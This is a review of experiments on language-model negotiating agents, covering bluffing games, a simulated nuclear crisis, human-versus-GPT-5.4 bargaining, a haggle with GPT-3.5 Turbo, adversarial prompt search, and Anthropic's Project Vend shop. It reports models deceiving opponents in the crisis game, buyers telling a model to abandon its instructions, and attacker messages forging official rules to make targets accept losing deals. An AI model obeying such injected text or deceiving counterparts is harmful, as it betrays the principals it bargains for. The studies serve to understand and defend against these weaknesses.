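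Seven language models played against one another and against three simple programs with fixed strategies. The table lists the players from strongest to weakest. It shows how often each accepted an offer without seeing it, and what share of its own offers were pure bluffs, made up entirely of worthless cards.

| Player | Accepted unseen | Pure bluffs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.3% | 8.8% |
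| TrackerAgent (program) | 0.0% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 32.1% | 7.0% |
| SetRaceAgent (program) | 34.8% | 23.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.3% | 15.7% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 45.1% | 17.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 28.6% | 15.2% |
| EconomyAgent (program) | 14.8% | 30.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% | 15.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 51.1% | 25.7% |

The models accepted unseen offers surprisingly often, given that they could test an offer for only 10 coins. A counteroffer of 10 coins beats a pure bluff, and if the offer is real, the player loses the animal but still receives the money. Some players may have accepted because they had no money left for a counteroffer, and the acceptance rates don't separate bluffs from real offers.

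Suspicion alone didn't win games. TrackerAgent never accepted an unseen offer and came second, but EconomyAgent and Claude Haiku 4.5 were also fairly suspicious and finished near the bottom. The strongest model, Gemini 3 Flash, bluffed opponents who had run out of money but made large, real offers to rich opponents competing for valuable animals. By contrast, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite once started a challenge with no money, which any opponent with 10 coins could beat.

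A buyer can rarely test a final demand with so little to lose. If the agent refuses a seller who really is obstinate, it loses the whole 20. But if the seller allows a counteroffer, the agent can make one as a similar test, and usually should before giving way. The benchmark had no human players, and it provides weaker evidence about the strongest agents because Müller and Müller chose inexpensive models and set them to reason only briefly.

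### Unpredictability in simulated crises

The fullest test so far of feigned madness, in Ellsberg's sense, with language models is a simulated nuclear crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with no human players. Each turn, both models announced what they intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Each model could compare its opponent's past announcements with what that opponent then did, a record that is often unavailable in ordinary bargaining.

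Threats seldom made an opponent back down. Payne could observe opponents' responses to 268 nuclear-level actions by the models, ranging from alerts to strikes, and the opponents de-escalated only 25% of the time. The few threats that worked came from players that had already shown they would follow through. This agrees with the calculation about past refusals, in which the estimate changed in response to conduct but not words.

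Gemini came closest to using a madman strategy. It described unpredictability as a deliberate strategy in 29% of its turns, compared with 14% for Claude and none for GPT-5.2, and referred to the "rationality of irrationality". Its actions matched its announcements only half the time. It won 4 of its 12 games against the other two models, and opponents rated it not credible far more often than they did either of them.

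Claude did much better with more selective deception, winning 8 of 12 games. When the stakes were low, it did what it had announced 84% of the time. In the middle range of escalation, it went further than announced 70% of the time. Its opponents never adapted, although the pattern was in their records. At one point, GPT-5.2 interpreted Claude's habit of going further than announced as poor self-control. Payne thinks GPT-5.2 was projecting its own restraint onto Claude and so missed a deliberate strategy. This is a case of a model misjudging an opponent by expecting it to reason as the model itself would, but Claude gained by doing more than it threatened, whereas a bluffer does less.

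A reputation for restraint was also useful in games with a deadline. GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline against the other models, partly because they learned that it wouldn't escalate. With a deadline, it won 6 of 8 games, sometimes by striking at the last moment. In one of these games, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be cover for a real attack, but still predicted restraint. An agent that has seen many bluffs can overestimate the chance that the next threat is also a bluff.

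Gemini's poor record fits McManus's finding that a reputation for madness rarely helps leaders, but 12 games are too few to separate the effect of the strategy from that of the model's general ability. The prompts also described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, so some of the erratic play came from the role. The biggest difference from a purchase is that the models never used any of their eight options for giving ground, which ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender. Acting mad therefore could not win concessions from these opponents, whereas models playing buyers and sellers often concede.

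## What happened when people bargained with AI agents

In most of the tests of bluffs and threats, models bargained with other models. A person can get a better deal from an AI agent than from another person either because the person demands more or because the agent accepts less. Distinguishing these causes requires an experiment in which some people bargain with an agent and others bargain with a person, under the same rules.

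### Ten rounds against GPT-5.4

Fu and colleagues ran such an experiment with three groups of 26. The first was the Osaka students whose opening offers to one another averaged 41.7. The second group knowingly played the same three-stage game against GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model. The third group also played against GPT-5.4, but each participant had a 50% chance of being paid according to what the agent had earned against someone else. Points that people gave the agent could therefore go to another participant, much as a purchasing agent's savings go to the person it buys for.

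Everyone played ten rounds and changed roles at random. Each delay again cut the first player's points to 60% of their value and the second player's to 40%. The two sides exchanged only numbers. The agent's prompt contained the rules, identified the opponent as human, and instructed the agent to earn as many points as possible, with no advice on strategy. The agent had no memory of earlier rounds.

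| | Person against person | Person against GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's points could go to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's average opening offer | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| Even splits among 130 opening offers | 27 | 9 | 11 |
| People's average earnings, moving first | 51.4 | 56.3 | 55.7 |
| People's average earnings, moving second | 38.0 | 36.7 | 40.2 |
| Negotiations that ended with no deal | 11 of 130 | 5 of 260 | 0 of 260 |

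People offered the agent less than they offered one another, and those who moved first earned almost 5 points more against it. Fu and colleagues call this a stronger first-mover advantage, and it looks like exploitation.

Most of the extra earnings came from avoiding failed negotiations, though. Eleven negotiations between people ended with nothing for either side, while every negotiation that a person opened with the agent ended in a deal. Excluding those eleven failures, first movers facing people averaged 56.1 points, almost exactly what first movers earned against the agent. First movers facing the agent made lower offers, which won them slightly better terms when it accepted at once. But the agent refused 20 of the 130 offers in this group, and the delay cancelled most of what the accepted offers had gained.

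### How low could a person go?

Fu and colleagues also gave GPT-5.4 every possible opening offer from 0 to 100, 100 times each. When the model refused an offer, it usually proposed 60 points for the first player and 40 for itself. After the delay, those 60 points are worth 36. The table estimates what a first player would earn on average from each offer if that player accepted the agent's usual counteroffer whenever it refused.

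| Offer to the agent | How often it accepted | First player's average earnings |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 30% | 48 |
| 30 | 62% | 57 |
| 34 | 84% | 61 |
| 38 | 98% | 61 |

A player who knew these acceptance rates could average about 61 points, 5 more than the participants averaged. But that is only about 1 point more than a player would get by offering 40 every time, which the agent almost always accepted. By the measure of exploitability used here, studying this agent's habits would have gained a player very little.

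An agent that cared only about points would have been much easier to exploit. The second player can expect at most 16 points from refusing, so a rational one accepts 17, and the first player could earn 83. GPT-5.4 lost points by refusing in all 20 cases in the second group, because even its own counteroffer would have given it less than the offer it refused. These refusals also made low offers unprofitable for the first player.

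It is unclear why the agent refused. Its usual counteroffer is the one that backward induction recommends in the second stage. The agent may have compared an offer of 30 with the 40 points it planned to keep, and overlooked that the delay would cut those 40 points to 16. Or it may favour a 60–40 split, which it also proposed in 128 of the 130 rounds it opened in the second group.

The model's explanations of its opening offers give some evidence of whether it expected a rational counterpart. Fu and colleagues collected 260 of them in a separate exercise, in which the model offered 40 three-quarters of the time and the textbook 16 a tenth of the time. In one explanation, it worked out that the other player would do better by accepting anything from 17 up, but it offered 40 "to make acceptance attractive while keeping a strong share for myself". It seems to have worked out the rational answer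 but not expected a person to act on it. The explanations rarely mentioned fairness. A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, but these were consistent with its offers.

### People who refused to take 40

In the second group, the agent nearly always opened by offering 40, and people turned down 18 of its 130 opening offers. Their counteroffers averaged 19 for the agent and 81 for themselves, which is almost exactly what the seller who wants 80 of the 100 demands.

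Refusing was a poor choice, because 81 points were worth only 32 to these people after the delay, while accepting would nearly always have brought them 40. All five of the group's failed negotiations began with one of these refusals. The group's average earnings imply that people who refused ended up with about 15 points on average.

The students could hardly have done better, because the rules gave them nothing to gain by holding out. Even if the agent had given up all 100 points in the second stage, they would have been worth no more than the 40 on offer in the first. A first player who turned down the agent's counteroffer of 60 also had nothing to gain, since that offer was already worth 36, the most he could get in the last stage. And because the agent kept no memory of earlier rounds, nobody could build a reputation by refusing. A supplier who loses little by waiting, or who deals repeatedly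 with an agent that keeps records, has advantages that these students lacked.

Some of the refusals may have been tests of the agent rather than expressions of anger, but it is hard to say. In the survey afterwards, people who had faced the agent reported less anger than those who had faced people, and fewer said they had punished unfair offers. Slightly more said they had probed for the lowest amount their counterpart would accept, although that difference may be due to chance.

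People learned from the agents. Opening offers fell by almost a point a round in all three groups. At that rate, offers to the agent would fall from about 42 in the first round to 34 in the last, which is within the most profitable range. People who moved second almost stopped refusing the agent's offers in the later rounds. In the duopoly experiment, by contrast, people who played the best-response program again were more likely to keep their quantity large throughout, because the program responded by cutting its own.

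Fu and colleagues conclude that learning changed how people bargained without raising their earnings, which is true of the three groups taken together. However, one of their regressions suggests that first movers gained about 0.7 points a round against the agent, while those facing people, if anything, lost a little. Ten rounds may be too few to show how much someone would improve with practice.

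People moving first offered no more when the agent's points might go to another participant than when they went to nobody. People moving second accepted more of the uneven offers, 97.6% compared with 86.0%. They earned more as a result, because refusing an offer of 40 had been a mistake. Most of them said the payment rule had little effect on their decisions, although nearly all had understood it.

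These results come from 78 students, one model and one short prompt, and a different prompt could have changed them a lot. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) covers 9,840 supply-chain negotiations among nine models, with no human participants. The split of the surplus depended most on how patient the prompt told the agent to be. GPT-5.4 might have conceded far more if its prompt had told it to close quickly.

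### Retailers facing a model

A second experiment was even less favourable to people. In *Haggling with a Bot* (2026), which Fu and colleagues summarise, Chen and Huang had people play retailers who bargained with language-model suppliers over a wholesale price and a quantity. In most conditions, the results resembled those of earlier negotiations between people. But in the condition where the retailers carried the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange only structured offers, the models won higher wholesale prices and took more of the surplus than human suppliers had.

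On average, people didn't beat the language models in Chen and Huang's study, which suggests that the models weren't easy to exploit. The models had their advantage where people couldn't argue with them, so conversation may help people somewhat, but apparently only enough to do as well as they would with a human supplier. A few skilled manipulators could still have beaten the models without changing the average much, and nothing in the summary suggests that Chen and Huang encouraged anyone to bluff or feign irrationality.

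Real suppliers may have little reason to develop such skills yet. Herold, Heller and colleagues (2025) report in *Brave new procurement deals* that procurement staff use the first AI negotiating tools for non-critical purchases. A supplier selling something minor won't spend a week studying the buyer's agent, but it might if it sold to thousands of firms using the same agent.

### Haggling with ChatGPT over a used car

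In the experiment behind *Negotiating with LLMS*, visitors to a public event in central Europe bargained to buy an imaginary used car from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model now several generations old. They could say whatever they liked. The model's prompt contained the price range for similar cars ($10,000 to $50,000), an opening price of $45,000, and instructions to negotiate hard and get the highest price it could.

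About 60% of the 41 negotiations ended in a deal, at an average price of $21,700 with a standard deviation of $11,300. Around a quarter of the buyers failed to get below $30,000, the middle of the range, and about a tenth got below $10,000. One buyer got the car for free, and in a test beforehand, the model agreed to pay the buyer to take the car.

The transcripts include a rare open threat from a person to a language model. One buyer wrote that he would beat the seller up if he didn't get the car. The model replied that threats were not an acceptable way to negotiate and invited him to continue respectfully, but showed no sign of having considered whether a person could physically harm a chatbot. When another buyer insulted it, the model suggested ending the conversation. Neither buyer won a concession, although two cases are too few to establish a rule.

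Stubborn buyers had mixed results. One typed only the numbers 9,000, then 20,000, then 15,000, and the model dropped its price to $40,000, then $35,000, then $30,000. Other buyers who named low prices this way also got large reductions, up to a point. But another buyer offered around $20,000 three times, and the model stayed at $40,000. People commonly gave up when the model refused twice or more to lower its price, ending the negotiation without a sale.

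Repetition worked better when it came with a complaint. A buyer wrote that without an airbag the car was worth only its scrap value, and the model cut its price to $3,000. He pasted the same sentence again, and the model cut the price to $2,000. Repeating a claim that an agent has already taken into account gives it no new information and should change nothing, but the model responded as if the buyer had pointed out a second fault.

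Some buyers got very low prices by telling the model to abandon its instructions. This weakness has nothing to do with what a model expects of a counterpart.

The lowest prices show how far buyers could push GPT-3.5 Turbo down, but not how much more it conceded than a human seller would have, since nobody bargained with a human seller. The prompt also didn't set a firm minimum price, so there was no fixed surplus to divide. And because the car was imaginary, buyers had little to lose if a deal failed, which made it easier for them to walk away, or threaten to, than it would be for real customers.

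Shoppers tried similar tricks on a commercial haggling bot in 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that social media users who couldn't fool it compared their discounts instead. One of them assumed the retailer had set the price limits in separate software and used the language model only for the conversation. If so, no argument could get a buyer a price below the limit.

### What people expect from a machine

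People may treat agents more harshly because of what they expect from them. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* reports an April 2024 experiment in which 72 students played three-player games, trying to guess two-thirds of the average guess. Their guesses averaged 29 against two other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude. The share who guessed 0, the textbook answer, rose from 4% to 15%.

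Of the 11 students who chose 0 against the models, six said the models would be able to reason their way to 0. Four expected the models to cooperate by choosing 0 so that everyone would share the prize. Both models actually guessed 50. The students still won, because any guess below 50 wins against two opponents who guess 50.

The difference between 29 and 23 may partly reflect practice, since every student played against people first. In three of the four sessions, students had already played several similar games before the game against people compared here. The gap in those sessions was smaller, about 4 points, and could be due to chance.

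In some games, people don't seem to expect machines to be more rational than humans. Before the bargaining began in Osaka, participants predicted much the same offers from GPT-5.4 as from other students. They still offered it less, so a belief that machines are more rational can't fully explain the lower offers. They may have cared less about what GPT-5.4 earned.

In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) used only human players to separate how people treat AI from how AI behaves. They told 2,234 participants that some of the players they faced were AI agents, or people who had delegated their decisions to one. Participants did not know how they themselves were labelled to the others. Groups of three divided 12 points over ten rounds, and any two players could settle the division.

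In groups with both labels, players labelled as AI earned about 73 pence a round, roughly 18% less than the 88 or so earned by those labelled as human. Players with one opponent of each kind opened by offering about 3.3 points to the "human" and 2.5 to the "AI". Players labelled as AI were also left out of more deals, but most of the earnings gap came from getting smaller shares in the deals they joined. The gap was about as large when the label meant an agent acting for a person. This fits the result from Osaka, where first movers offered no more when someone else might receive the agent's points.

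An agent's principal may therefore do worse just because the other side knows it is dealing with an agent, however well the agent bargains. The experiment doesn't show that an agent's weaknesses cause this loss, because it didn't involve an agent.

Bargaining harder against a supposed AI didn't clearly earn people more in two-player deals, either. They kept 5.4 points on average when their partner was labeled an AI and 5.3 when the partner was labeled human, a difference that could be due to chance. The "AI" partners were actually people and bargained like people. A real agent might have accepted the low opening offer, in which case the same harsh bargaining would have earned more.

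### Do people really refuse a machine's offers?

An agent has reason to take a threat of refusal seriously if people often refuse even when refusing leaves them worse off. Researchers have not yet settled whether people do this as readily with a machine as with a person.

*Social Influences on Inequity Aversion in Children* describes an experiment by Sanfey and colleagues (2003) in which people refused unfair offers from a computer less often than unfair offers from a person. They still refused many of the computer's offers, even though no person would have received the larger share. By contrast, according to Fu and colleagues, Borthakur and colleagues (2025) found that people playing a repeated ultimatum game with an AI refused offers that favoured the AI more often than comparable offers from a person, and refused offers that favoured themselves less often. Ozkes and colleagues (2024) found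 no strong overall difference between human and algorithmic opponents in a single round, although people gave up more money when the algorithm's earnings went to a person. In Osaka, people accepted 86.0% of the agent's uneven opening offers and 85.3% of those from other people.

The experiments were run two decades apart with different machines, and a refusal doesn't mean the same thing in all of them. Refusing an offer in a single round only costs the player money, but in repeated play with the same AI it can also be an attempt to get a better offer next time. Borthakur and colleagues' participants may therefore have been bargaining as well as expressing a grievance, which would make their refusals more tactical than those of Sanfey's participants.

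People seem more consistent about giving a machine less. Dvorak and colleagues (2025) found that proposers offered less when a language model decided for the responder, which matches the results from Osaka. Erlei and colleagues (2022) found that many responders preferred a human opponent to an autonomous AI, even when the choice cost them money.

For GPT-5.4, the risk of refusal wasn't high enough to justify offering more than 40 points. People in the second group refused about one in seven of its opening offers, but it kept 60 points whenever they accepted. It therefore averaged at least 51, slightly more than the 50 it could have earned from even splits. Its advantage would have grown in the later rounds as people stopped refusing.

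### Could these experiments have caught someone pretending?

To recognise feigned irrationality, a researcher has to know what the person would really have accepted. The researcher can give each buyer or seller a private price limit, pay them what they earn from the deal, and let them write freely to the agent. The researcher can then compare a claim such as "I would rather scrap it" with the limit, and see what the person does when the agent refuses. Some participants would also need to bargain with people under the same rules, to show whether pretending gains more against an agent than against a person.

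None of these experiments has all of those features. The table shows what people could try in each one and what its results can reveal about pretending.

| Experiment | Who played whom | What people could try | Who gained | Could it detect feigning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | Students against GPT-5.4 or one another | Low offers, refusals, large counterdemands | First movers, mostly because fewer deals failed | No, people could send only numbers |
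| Chen and Huang | Retailers against model suppliers | Bargaining over price and quantity, in one condition through structured offers only | Usually neither side; the models in one condition | Not from the final terms alone |
| *Negotiating with LLMS* | Visitors against GPT-3.5 Turbo | Anything they could type | Some buyers, by very different amounts | Partly; invented faults are visible, but buyers' real limits are unknown |
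| Godazgar and colleagues | People against people, some labelled as AI | Low offers, choosing another partner | Players labelled as human | No, there was no agent to deceive |
| *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* | Students against ChatGPT and Claude | One guess | Anyone who guessed below 50 | No, nobody bargained |
| Borthakur and colleagues | People answering offers from an AI or a person | Repeated refusals | Each refusal cost both sides in that round | No, spite and tactics can look the same |

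## Whether expecting rationality is what makes agents concede

A seller who gets 80 of the 100 from an agent may think his stubbornness won it, when the agent would have given the same to a polite request. At least four explanations fit the concession:

1. The agent expects a rational counterpart and revises its view when the seller turns down good offers. It concludes that he is an obstinate type or that he has another customer.
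2. The agent wants to please, in the sense that its training rewarded agreeable replies.
3. The agent is credulous and believes what the seller says about his limits, his other customers or the rules.
4. The agent treats reaching a deal as a success in itself, whatever the deal is worth to its principal.

Only the first is the claim about rationality. Training a model to be helpful could plausibly produce all of the other three.

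### Three ways to tell them apart

A researcher could separate these explanations by changing one feature of the negotiation at a time. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Why the agent concedes | The seller is an AI, not a human | Nobody can check the seller's claims | The offer is worse than no deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expects rationality | Its concessions change | Little change | It refuses |
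| Wants to please | It concedes less, if the habit is specific to people | No change | It may accept |
| Believes what it hears | Little change | It concedes much less | It accepts only if misled about the offer or the cost of refusing |
| Values a deal for its own sake | No change | No change | It may accept |

For the first test, the researcher keeps every offer and message the same but tells the agent that the seller is an AI. Most of the models Kim tested treated AIs as more rational than people, so an agent that concedes because of what it expects should now behave differently. Whether it will concede more or less is harder to predict. An agent that is surer that the seller is rational has less reason to think the seller is obstinate and should hold out longer, but it also has more reason to take a refusal as a sign that the seller has another customer, and to concede.

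Araujo and Uhlig's ultimatum game comes close to this test and shows how ambiguous the results can be. GPT-5 mini offered people more than it offered AIs, perhaps because it expected people to refuse low offers, or perhaps because it favored them. Gemma offered people less than it offered AIs, so favoring people can't explain its offers. Both models were also making opening offers rather than responding to demands.

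In the second test, the researcher tells the agent that it can't check anything the seller says and that the seller can lie without penalty. A credulous agent should concede much less after this warning. An agent that expects rationality should concede about as much as before, because it should already have been discounting the seller's words and judging him by the offers he refused.

*Mind or Message?* (2026) offers partial evidence on this from 160 pairs of negotiating agents. Their deals wasted 19.5% of the available joint value when the agents disclosed information honestly and 21.6% when they disclosed it strategically, a difference that could be due to chance. Deception therefore wasn't the main reason for the waste. But joint value is the two sides' combined gain, so a credulous agent could lose a lot to its counterpart without changing the total.

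The third test is the most decisive. The manufacturer can buy the part elsewhere for 600. If the seller demands 620, the agent's best response is to buy elsewhere, even if it is certain that he will never take less. *PieArena* (2026), a benchmark for negotiating agents, states formally that a negotiator should not rationally accept a deal worth less than its payoff from walking away. Beliefs about the seller affect how much surplus the agent can hope to keep, but they can't justify paying more than 600.

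An agent might, however, accept a loss today to win profitable business later, or the seller's confidence might make it doubt that the part is still available elsewhere for 600. An experiment can rule out both by fixing the outside option in the rules and ending after one deal. Another benchmark, *TERMS-Bench* (2026), counts reaching an agreement when no acceptable deal exists as a separate failure from misjudging the opponent.

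### An opponent that learned only from profit

In *Profit is the Red Team*, Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that applies the third test. Two players had up to ten turns to divide 100 points. Each had a private cost of 30, deducted only if they made a deal. A deal therefore created a surplus of 40 points, and an even split gave each player a net 20. Both got zero if they made no deal, so a player who accepted fewer than 30 points did worse than with no deal.

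The target was one of five openly available models or OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Its prompt contained the rules, its own cost and an instruction to maximise its payoff. GPT-5.2 also played the attacker in every game, at first with the same kind of plain prompt. The researchers then searched for a better prompt over five rounds. In each round, they generated variations, tested each one against the target, and kept the four that earned the most. They tried at most about 60 prompts for each target. They selected prompts only by profit, and nobody told the attacker to lie, threaten or feign anything.

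The researchers then ran 20 games with the plain prompt and 20 with the best prompt they had found. The last column of the table shows how each target did after the researchers added rules to its prompt based on its past losses.

| Target | Attacker's surplus, plain prompt | Attacker's surplus, best prompt | Target's surplus, best prompt | Target's surplus with added rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
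| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.5 | 65.0 | −25.0 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.0 | 64.5 | −24.5 | 5.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.5 | 57.9 | −17.9 | 1.6 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.0 | 55.3 | −15.3 | 4.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.3 | 42.4 | −2.4 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.3 | 39.1 | −13.1 | 9.3 |

The attacker's average payoff rose from about 20 points, the payoff from an even split, to between 39 and 65. GPT-OSS-120B did worst, typically keeping only 5 of the 100 points. After its cost of 30, that left it 25 points worse off than if it had refused.

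GPT-5.2 seems to have held out best because it avoided the trap in about a third of its games. The attacker averaged less than 40 against it, and the two sides' averages add up to 26 instead of 40. If both averages come from the same 20 games, only 13 ended in a deal. In those 13, the attacker averaged about 60 and GPT-5.2 lost about 20 on average, which is worse than GLM-4.6's average.

No belief about the attacker's character can justify these losses, with the possible exception of Kimi-K2's very small loss. Kimi-K2 ended up close to zero surplus, where a player who cares only about money is indifferent between accepting a final offer and getting no deal, so its own textbook rationality could explain most of what it gave up.

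The pattern was similar in other games. In one, two players could fund a project that cost 100 and was worth 70 to each of them. GPT-OSS-120B paid the whole cost and lost 30, while the attacker gained 70. In a trading game, the attacker averaged more than the entire 40-point surplus against every target except GPT-5.2.

### False rules and false limits

The successful prompts used urgency, false rules and false constraints, such as claims that an offer was about to expire, that the game penalised long negotiations, or that the attacker had no power to offer more. Wang and colleagues describe these mainly as negotiating tactics, and say that the attacker did not rely primarily on tricks for overriding a model's instructions.

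Their own examples make that hard to accept. In the game of dividing 100 points, they sorted the attacker's messages into six types, and four of these imitated official notices or instructions about the game, much as a human negotiator might forge a memo from the buyer's head office. A target that obeys such a message is credulous, whether or not it expects its counterpart to be rational.

The games with the plain prompt are also evidence that the targets conceded out of credulity rather than a wish to please. The attacker in those games was the same model and was already instructed to maximise its payoff, but it got only an even split. If the targets had been ready to accept anything to be agreeable or close a deal, a greedy offer should have been enough to get more. But the attacker with the plain prompt may have made few greedy offers.

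One tactic from the project game looks much more like the seller's ultimatum. The attacker claimed that it could contribute no more than 20, so the target would have to pay 80. Even a target that believed this should have refused, because the project was worth only 70 to it. In one example, the attacker then raised its supposed limit to 40, leaving the target to pay 60. The target would now gain 10 by agreeing. Whether it should hold out for more depended on whether it believed the new limit, which it had good reason to doubt because the attacker had just abandoned the old one.

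No people took part in these experiments. But the search covered only 60 prompts and the messages were in ordinary language, so someone who dealt with many copies of the same agent could probably find similar messages by trial and error.

To protect the targets, Wang and colleagues showed each target model the games with its worst losses, had it summarise its recurring mistakes as a short list of rules, and put those rules at the start of its prompt. All six targets then made a profit on average against the same attacker, with gains of 8 to 32 points. The models could identify their mistakes afterwards, so an inability to compare an offer with zero probably doesn't explain their losses.

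The rules didn't restore an even split. The targets averaged between 1.6 and 9.3 points, well below 20, which could mean they refused many offers or accepted poor ones. The attacker also kept the same prompt, so the rules may have covered tricks the target had already seen. Wang and colleagues report preliminary evidence that most of the protected targets also did well against newly optimised attackers, while a minority needed more rounds of training against them.

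### Knowing what the other side wants

If agents conceded because they misjudged their counterparts, better information should help them. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, tested this by having two copies of Qwen3-235B, a large open model, bargain over a car. The copies had to agree on ten terms, including price, delivery date, colour and warranty. In some negotiations, one or both received a ranked list of the other's priorities. The researchers ran 100 negotiations for each arrangement and scored the deals from 0 (no better than walking away) to 1 (ideal).

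Giving the seller the buyer's list helped the buyer, whose average score rose from 0.65 to 0.72 while the seller's fell from 0.45 to 0.40. The seller's written reasoning showed that the seller understood what the buyer wanted, but it used this knowledge to accommodate the buyer and got little in return. For instance, when the seller gave up its preferred car model or interior, it didn't get a noticeably higher price.

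As a buyer, the same model behaved differently, and its offers tended to go against what it inferred the seller wanted. A general tendency to please would affect both roles, so the pattern looks more like a habit of serving customers. A purchasing agent might therefore be harder to exploit than a sales agent built on the same model, although the buyers made poor trades too.

The final price was strongly related to the first price that either side proposed and only weakly related to how much each side cared about price. This is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number mentioned, and it doesn't fit neatly into any of the four explanations. A seller who opens very high could benefit from it without seeming irrational. Cosentino and colleagues didn't set the opening prices, so the link is only a correlation.

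The agents also had to state, before each offer, what they would give up and what they wanted in return. This made individual offers tidier but didn't make the deals more efficient. The proportion of failed negotiations rose from 13% to 20% among agents that knew each other's preferences.

An agent can't tell from a list of preferences whether the other side will walk away, so the experiment tested only part of what a bargainer needs to predict. Still, it shows that correcting an agent's beliefs about its counterpart may do little if the agent doesn't act on them.

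*Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, compares language models' play in auctions, markets and public goods games with the equilibrium, which can be calculated exactly. It finds that the models concede too much and are vulnerable to anchoring and pressure. An agent that expected rational opponents and gave its best response to them wouldn't concede more than the equilibrium requires. The paper's abstract describes the weakness but doesn't identify its cause, and neither did the tournament in which the rigid Tough strategy exposed several models.

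Some agents seem to put reaching a deal ahead of its terms. In *Mind or Message?*, 96.2% of the pairs reached a deal, in about six turns on average, but 76.6% of the deals missed an issue on which both sides wanted the same thing. An agent in a hurry to agree might miss such an issue, but so might a careless one, and neither side has to concede anything to settle it.

*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) studied agents trading with one another on behalf of consumers and found that they sometimes overspent or made unreasonable deals. According to *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025), the same research also found that some agents failed to agree on deals that would have benefited both sides. A simple preference for closing deals can explain the overspending but not the failures to agree.

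### A shop that couldn't say no

The best-known field case is the first phase of the experiment described in Anthropic's *Project Vend*. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Its instructions were to make a profit, and it chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, who were Anthropic employees, through the office chat system.

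The shop lost money. Employees talked the agent into issuing discount codes and lowering prices it had already quoted, and it gave some items away, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. When one employee questioned the point of a 25% employee discount in a shop where 99% of the customers were employees, the agent agreed and announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

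Anthropic speculated that training Claude to be a helpful assistant had made it far too willing to grant requests for discounts. Expecting rationality explains very little here, because the customers showed no sign of obstinacy and did nothing that a rational customer wouldn't do. Customers lose nothing by asking for a discount, so a shopkeeper that expects them to be rational should expect them to ask.

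But a wish to please doesn't explain every loss. The agent priced metal cubes below cost because it hadn't researched what they cost. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sold online for $15, the agent said only that it would keep the request in mind, though accepting would have pleased the customer and made a profit.

For the second phase, Anthropic used the newer Claude Sonnet 4.0 and 4.5, gave the agent better tools, and appointed another Claude agent as its chief executive. The business improved, and Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) attributes much of the improvement to procedures that made the agent check costs and delivery times before quoting a price.

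After the chief executive arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But it approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, although both meant giving up all the revenue from a sale. The rule against discounts had apparently shifted the generosity to refunds and credits, as one would expect if the underlying habit hadn't changed.

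The second phase also included a clear case of credulity. During a vote on a name for the chief executive, an employee claimed without evidence that a whole part of the company had voted for one option. The shopkeeping agent believed the claim and ended up announcing that a member of staff had become the actual chief executive.

Anthropic still suspected that helpfulness training caused many of the problems, and compared the models' outlook to that of "a friend who just wants to be nice". It didn't test this by running the same shop with a model that lacked such training. The customers were also colleagues who enjoyed testing the agent and had little at stake.

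### An agent that really does expect rationality

The clearest example of an agent that expects rational counterparts comes from *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), and it isn't a language model. In the study, 216 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. A green chip was worth $0.50 to everyone, and each player had a private value between $0.10 and $1.00 for every other colour. The players took turns proposing swaps, nine in all, and people received their gains in real money.

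The researchers replayed the same games with groups of GPT-4o agents, Gemini 1.5 Pro agents (both models from May 2024), and copies of a purpose-built program they call a Bayesian agent. Each agent played only against others of its kind. In the three-colour version, people captured 59% of the largest possible gain from trade, GPT-4o agents 62%, and Bayesian agents up to 80%.

People mostly proposed swapping about equal numbers of chips. The language models often offered more chips than they asked for, in some cases five for one, and proposed swaps that would have left them worse off more often than people did. Other language models readily accepted these offers. Qian and colleagues suggest three possible causes: training on cooperative dialogue, a cautious passivity, and a learned dislike of unequal outcomes. None of these involves expecting the other side to be rational. Players couldn't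 exchange messages, so nobody could threaten the models or beg them for better terms.

The Bayesian agents bargained much harder. They assumed that a player accepts any swap that brings an immediate gain, which is close to the definition of a rational counterpart. In this game, that expectation led them to ask for more chips than they offered rather than concede, and other players frequently rejected their proposals.

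But the program also has the weakness that the strict form of the claim describes. When a player refuses a swap, the program rules out every private value at which that player would have gained from accepting, so a player could mislead it by refusing a good offer on purpose.

Suppose a Bayesian agent values blue chips at $0.90 and wants five of them from a person who values them at $0.20. This example leaves out the third player to keep the arithmetic simple.

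1. The agent knows only that the person's value is between $0.10 and $1.00. Its most profitable offer is $0.50 a chip, or five green chips for the five blue ones. The person would gain $1.50 by accepting.
2. He refuses. The agent concludes that blue chips must be worth at least $0.50 each to him.
3. Its most profitable offer is now $0.70 a chip, or seven green chips. He accepts and gains $2.50, while the agent's gain falls from $2.00 to $1.00.

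All four links of the claim hold in this example. The agent expects rationality, the person departs from it by refusing a profitable swap, the agent concedes because of the refusal, and the person profits. He takes a risk, since in the real game the third player might accept the first offer or the turns might run out. Qian and colleagues didn't let people play against the program, so nobody has shown that people would discover the trick.

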